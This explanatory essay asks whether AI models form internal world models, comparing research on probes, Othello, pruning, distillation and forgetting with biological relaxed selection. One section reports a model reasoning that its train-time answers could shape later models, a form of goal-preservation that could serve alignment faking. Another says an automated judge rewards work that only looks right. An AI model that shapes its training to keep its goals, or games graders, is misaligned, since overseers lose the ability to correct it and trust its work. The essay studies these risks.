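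Probes can also be too powerful. A probe that combines information across a whole story might do some of the tracking itself, so *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) separates such probes from those that read a model's state at a single sentence.

These models therefore encode a good deal about how objects move, but they may not maintain a complete and current map of where everything is. A chatbot needs such a map less than an animal does, because it can look back over the whole conversation. A blind cave fish, for example, has to remember the landmarks it has passed.

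### Accurate predictions from a poor model

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the next positions of the sun and planets from their previous positions alone. Its predictions were almost perfect for solar systems that were not in its training data (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum).

The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law depends on the masses of the planet and the sun and the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor, although a network that had learned the law should have needed few examples. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, three of which left out distance.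 When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time.

Predicting the planets' positions may not have required a law of force. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so each planet repeated the same ellipse. Kepler could predict such orbits decades before Newton explained them.

An experiment with Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs, gave a similar result. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of legal moves without showing it a board. A probe could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the network used its representation of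 the board.

Vafa and colleagues asked whether networks like this one would also use the board when learning something new. They gave small tasks, whose correct answers depended only on the board, to five types of network and measured whether each network treated identical boards alike and told different boards apart. The table compares networks that had first learned to predict Othello moves with networks that started from random weights. A perfect score is 1.

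| Type of network | Identical boards treated alike, random start | After learning moves | Different boards told apart, random start | After learning moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Learning the moves made four of the five networks better at treating identical boards alike, but made all five worse at telling different boards apart. Part of this drop may mean little, since a network that answers almost at random will often give different answers for different boards. But Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks were especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still produced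 a board with exactly the right legal moves, so it had kept as much of the board as its original task required.

The variety of the training data matters too. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. One gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, and its accuracy fell to 67% when the researchers closed 1% of the streets. Networks trained on random walks handled detours much better than those trained on efficient routes. All the networks depended equally on people, so the difference fits Lankester's claim about uniform conditions, not his claim about easy living.

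There is also good evidence of a predictive model in a trained agent. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, without a built-in planning procedure. The researchers could read from its internal activity which way it would push a box several moves later, and they could make it follow a different plan by changing that activity. The agent probably learned to look ahead because players who don't can easily get a box stuck.

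### Learning to predict what is hidden

An agent that can always see what is happening may have little use for prediction. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) tested this by letting an agent see its surroundings only part of the time. The agent had to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and keep it balanced by moving the cart back and forth.

At each moment, the agent saw the real cart and pole with a fixed probability. Otherwise it saw the output of a second network, which received the previous observation and the agent's last action. The agent couldn't tell which it was getting. The researchers rewarded the two networks only for balancing the pole, not for accurate predictions, so the second network would learn to predict the world only if doing so helped balance the pole.

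The agent still solved the task when it saw only 10% of the frames, and about half the time when it saw 5%, or one frame in 20 on average. To find out what the second network had learned, the researchers trained new agents entirely in the simulation it produced and then moved them to the real task. Some could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. The simulation was wrong in places, and in one version the pole came to rest at a slant.

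Freeman and colleagues found that when the agent saw the real world more often, the second network never learned how the cart and pole behave, because the agent could do without it. This is the closest experimental parallel to the converse, since a capacity failed to develop when something else made it unnecessary. Here that was a steady supply of observations, and the computer's electricity supply was the same however often the agent saw the world.

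The second network also learned mainly the hard part of the task. Swinging the pole up takes foresight, but once the pole is nearly upright, an occasional observation is enough to keep it there. For the easier task of balancing a pole that starts upright, the researchers showed that an agent could succeed with a model filled with random numbers, as long as the model did not make certain kinds of error.

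Language models face a milder version of the same problem all the time, because text leaves out most of what happens. A model predicts the next word of a story better if it can infer unstated facts, such as that the box is empty.

### Facts kept in a database

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained language models that could look up facts in a database. They used another model to find specific facts in Wikipedia, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and put 54.6 million of them in the database. They then trained the language models on the same articles, with a lookup inserted before each of these facts. The models were scored on whether they looked up the right fact, but not on whether they could have produced it themselves.

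This resembles relaxed selection, because training no longer penalized the network for a wrong birth date and so did little to make it store the right one. The table compares models with 382 million weights. The biography score is the percentage of a model's statements about people that a reference source supports, with a penalty for very short answers. The completion score is the percentage of sentences in which the model correctly supplied a missing word.

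| Model | Biographies | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Database model, with the database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Database model, without the database | 12.8 | 38.5 |

Without its database, the model completed about a quarter fewer sentences than the ordinary one. It did nearly as well on biographies, but the ordinary model did so poorly on these that there was little room to do worse. Some of the drop may also have come from the unfamiliar situation, since the model was trained with lookups that returned answers.

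Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the knowledge they had tried to move to the database stayed in the weights. A model can also predict many missing words from context, which may partly explain why the completion score did not fall further. On five tests of general language understanding, the database model did as well as the ordinary one. Its weights held fewer birth dates, but they still had to encode the general fact that people have birth dates for the model to look one up.

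The database removed much less from the network than the converse would suggest. It replaced isolated facts, and the network kept the general knowledge needed to use them. The model also came to depend on the database, much as *Buchnera* depends on its aphid for what it no longer makes. When the researchers deleted an entry, the model immediately lost that fact. These models were small, and larger ones might divide knowledge between weights and database differently.

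### Forgetting after further training

Further training may damage a network's model of the world. Engineers often fine-tune a general-purpose network, training it further on a narrower set of examples, which sometimes makes it worse at other things. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, but much of what seems forgotten is still in the network.

In 2023 Samyak Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small models until they stopped showing an ability they had learned earlier. The fine-tuning had mostly added a thin layer of new behaviour on top of the old ability, which came back after a little training on a related task. The same year, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan recovered some lost abilities without any training, by translating the question into another language. The fine-tuning examples had been mostly in English, so a question in another language was less likely to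 trigger the new behaviour.

The cave fish that grew an eye after receiving a surface fish's lens is a good comparison. In both cases most of the machinery had survived, and a small change was enough to switch it off or on.

Drożdż and Heilbron's story test shows how easily better answers can be mistaken for a new ability. They compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained to follow requests and answer questions. The tuned models were up to 52 percentage points better at stating where an object was. But when the researchers looked only at the probabilities that a model gave to each place, tuning brought no consistent improvement, and it slightly damaged the ability in the smallest model of one family, whose score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

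How much a model forgets depends on how it is trained on a new task. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, caused less forgetting than training it to copy supplied answers, even when both methods taught the new task equally well. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those it gave before training. This loss looks like a side effect of learning the new task rather than drift, which can happen without one.

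Biologists can rarely observe the selection that produced a side effect, but AI researchers may become able to measure it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

### Pruning and distillation

Companies also shrink models to save money. In pruning, engineers remove weights or whole layers that seem to contribute little. Tian Jin and colleagues found in 2023 that removing more than about 30% of a model's weights clearly damaged its recall of facts from training, but the model could still use information in its prompt after losing 60% to 70% of its weights.

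Losing facts before the ability to use a prompt makes sense if each fact depends on a few weights, while nearly every task uses that ability. Similarly, in the blind Chinese cave fish, genes used mainly for pigment decayed faster than genes that also had other functions. This order also means that pruning and an external database both tend to remove specific facts first.

Some of the damage is quick to repair. Andrey Gromov and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could remove up to half the layers of some open models with little change on question-answering tests after brief retraining. Mengzhou Xia and colleagues cut a model of seven billion weights down to 1.3 and 2.7 billion, then retrained the smaller models with about 3% of the compute needed to train comparable ones from scratch. A pruned model can lose half its layers in an afternoon and regain much of its performance within weeks,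 unlike a streamlined ocean bacterium.

Distillation is different because it starts with a new network, the student, which learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. An ability that the teacher never shows may not reach the student. Bruce Lee and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with models they had trained to suppress an ability. A little retraining quickly restored the ability in those models, so it had only been hidden. Students distilled from them took much longer to learn it, in some tests about as long as networks that had never seen the relevant data.

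A fine-tuned model may therefore still have an ability it no longer uses, whereas a distilled student may never have learned it. The two may behave identically until someone trains them on that ability, when the fine-tuned model would probably recover it faster than the student could learn it.

A model trained on another model's output can also pick up traits that the output doesn't seem to contain. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. Student models trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if they had started from the same base model as the teacher.

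### Reasoning about training

The lost-task rule predicts that AI systems will know little about their own upkeep unless they have some use for the knowledge. Training is part of that upkeep, and it also changes what the system does. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a Chinese model that sometimes takes this into account. Højmark and Newman work at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and were reading transcripts of routine tests of the model.

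They noticed that the model occasionally reasoned that its answers might become training data and affect how later models behave. For instance, it might consider that misbehaving now could make similar behaviour more likely in future. Nobody had asked it to think about this, and the tests did not mention training. The model appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in one of its internal models during training.

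This is at least a simple model of the people and processes that maintain the system, because it links a present action to a later change. It is weaker evidence than an experiment. GLM-5.3 was presumably trained on a lot of text about how companies train AI, so it may be repeating that text, and the transcripts do not show how accurate its expectations are.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reinforcement learning, where a model can score better by working out what the grader will reward. If so, the model learned about its keepers because they decide which of its behaviours continue, and its dependence on them gave it more to learn. Dogs may have become attentive to human gestures for a similar reason.

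### What paid work selects for

Developers increasingly want systems that can finish long jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures this ability with 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, data analysis and product design. The Decoder reports that the projects were worth $144,000 in total and came from 358 freelancers. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the percentage of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

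When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes later models that helped the company's engineers finish software migrations they could not otherwise have done. The keepers now select for long and varied work, whereas conditions inside an aphid are uniform. Projects in the index include drawing a new floor plan from a scanned drawing and photographs, and making an advertisement for a tree-care company.

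A score on jobs like these cannot show that a system has a rich model of the world, even though the jobs seem to need one. In one project, the client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who saw only the picture would have overestimated how well the system understood the room.

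An automated judge often made this kind of mistake. The Center for AI Safety adjusted it to agree with human judges on earlier systems, then tried it on newer ones. The automated judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. If developers trained models to score well with such a judge, they would be selecting partly for work that looks right, much as the stinkbug experimenters selected bacteria for greener insects without getting more eggs.

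Feedback during the work also reduces the need to predict. The center's agents could take screenshots of their work, and a second agent criticised each result until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. An agent that can check and redo its work needs less foresight than one with a single attempt, just as Freeman's agent needed no model of the pole when it could see the pole all the time. Nobody has shown that the center's agents meet the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem, so the theorem does not settle whether they need to predict.

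Success on one set of jobs may not carry over to another. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. A more direct way to test whether an agent has a model of the world would be to have it predict the result of each step before taking it, or to change something halfway through a job and see whether it revises the right parts of its plan.
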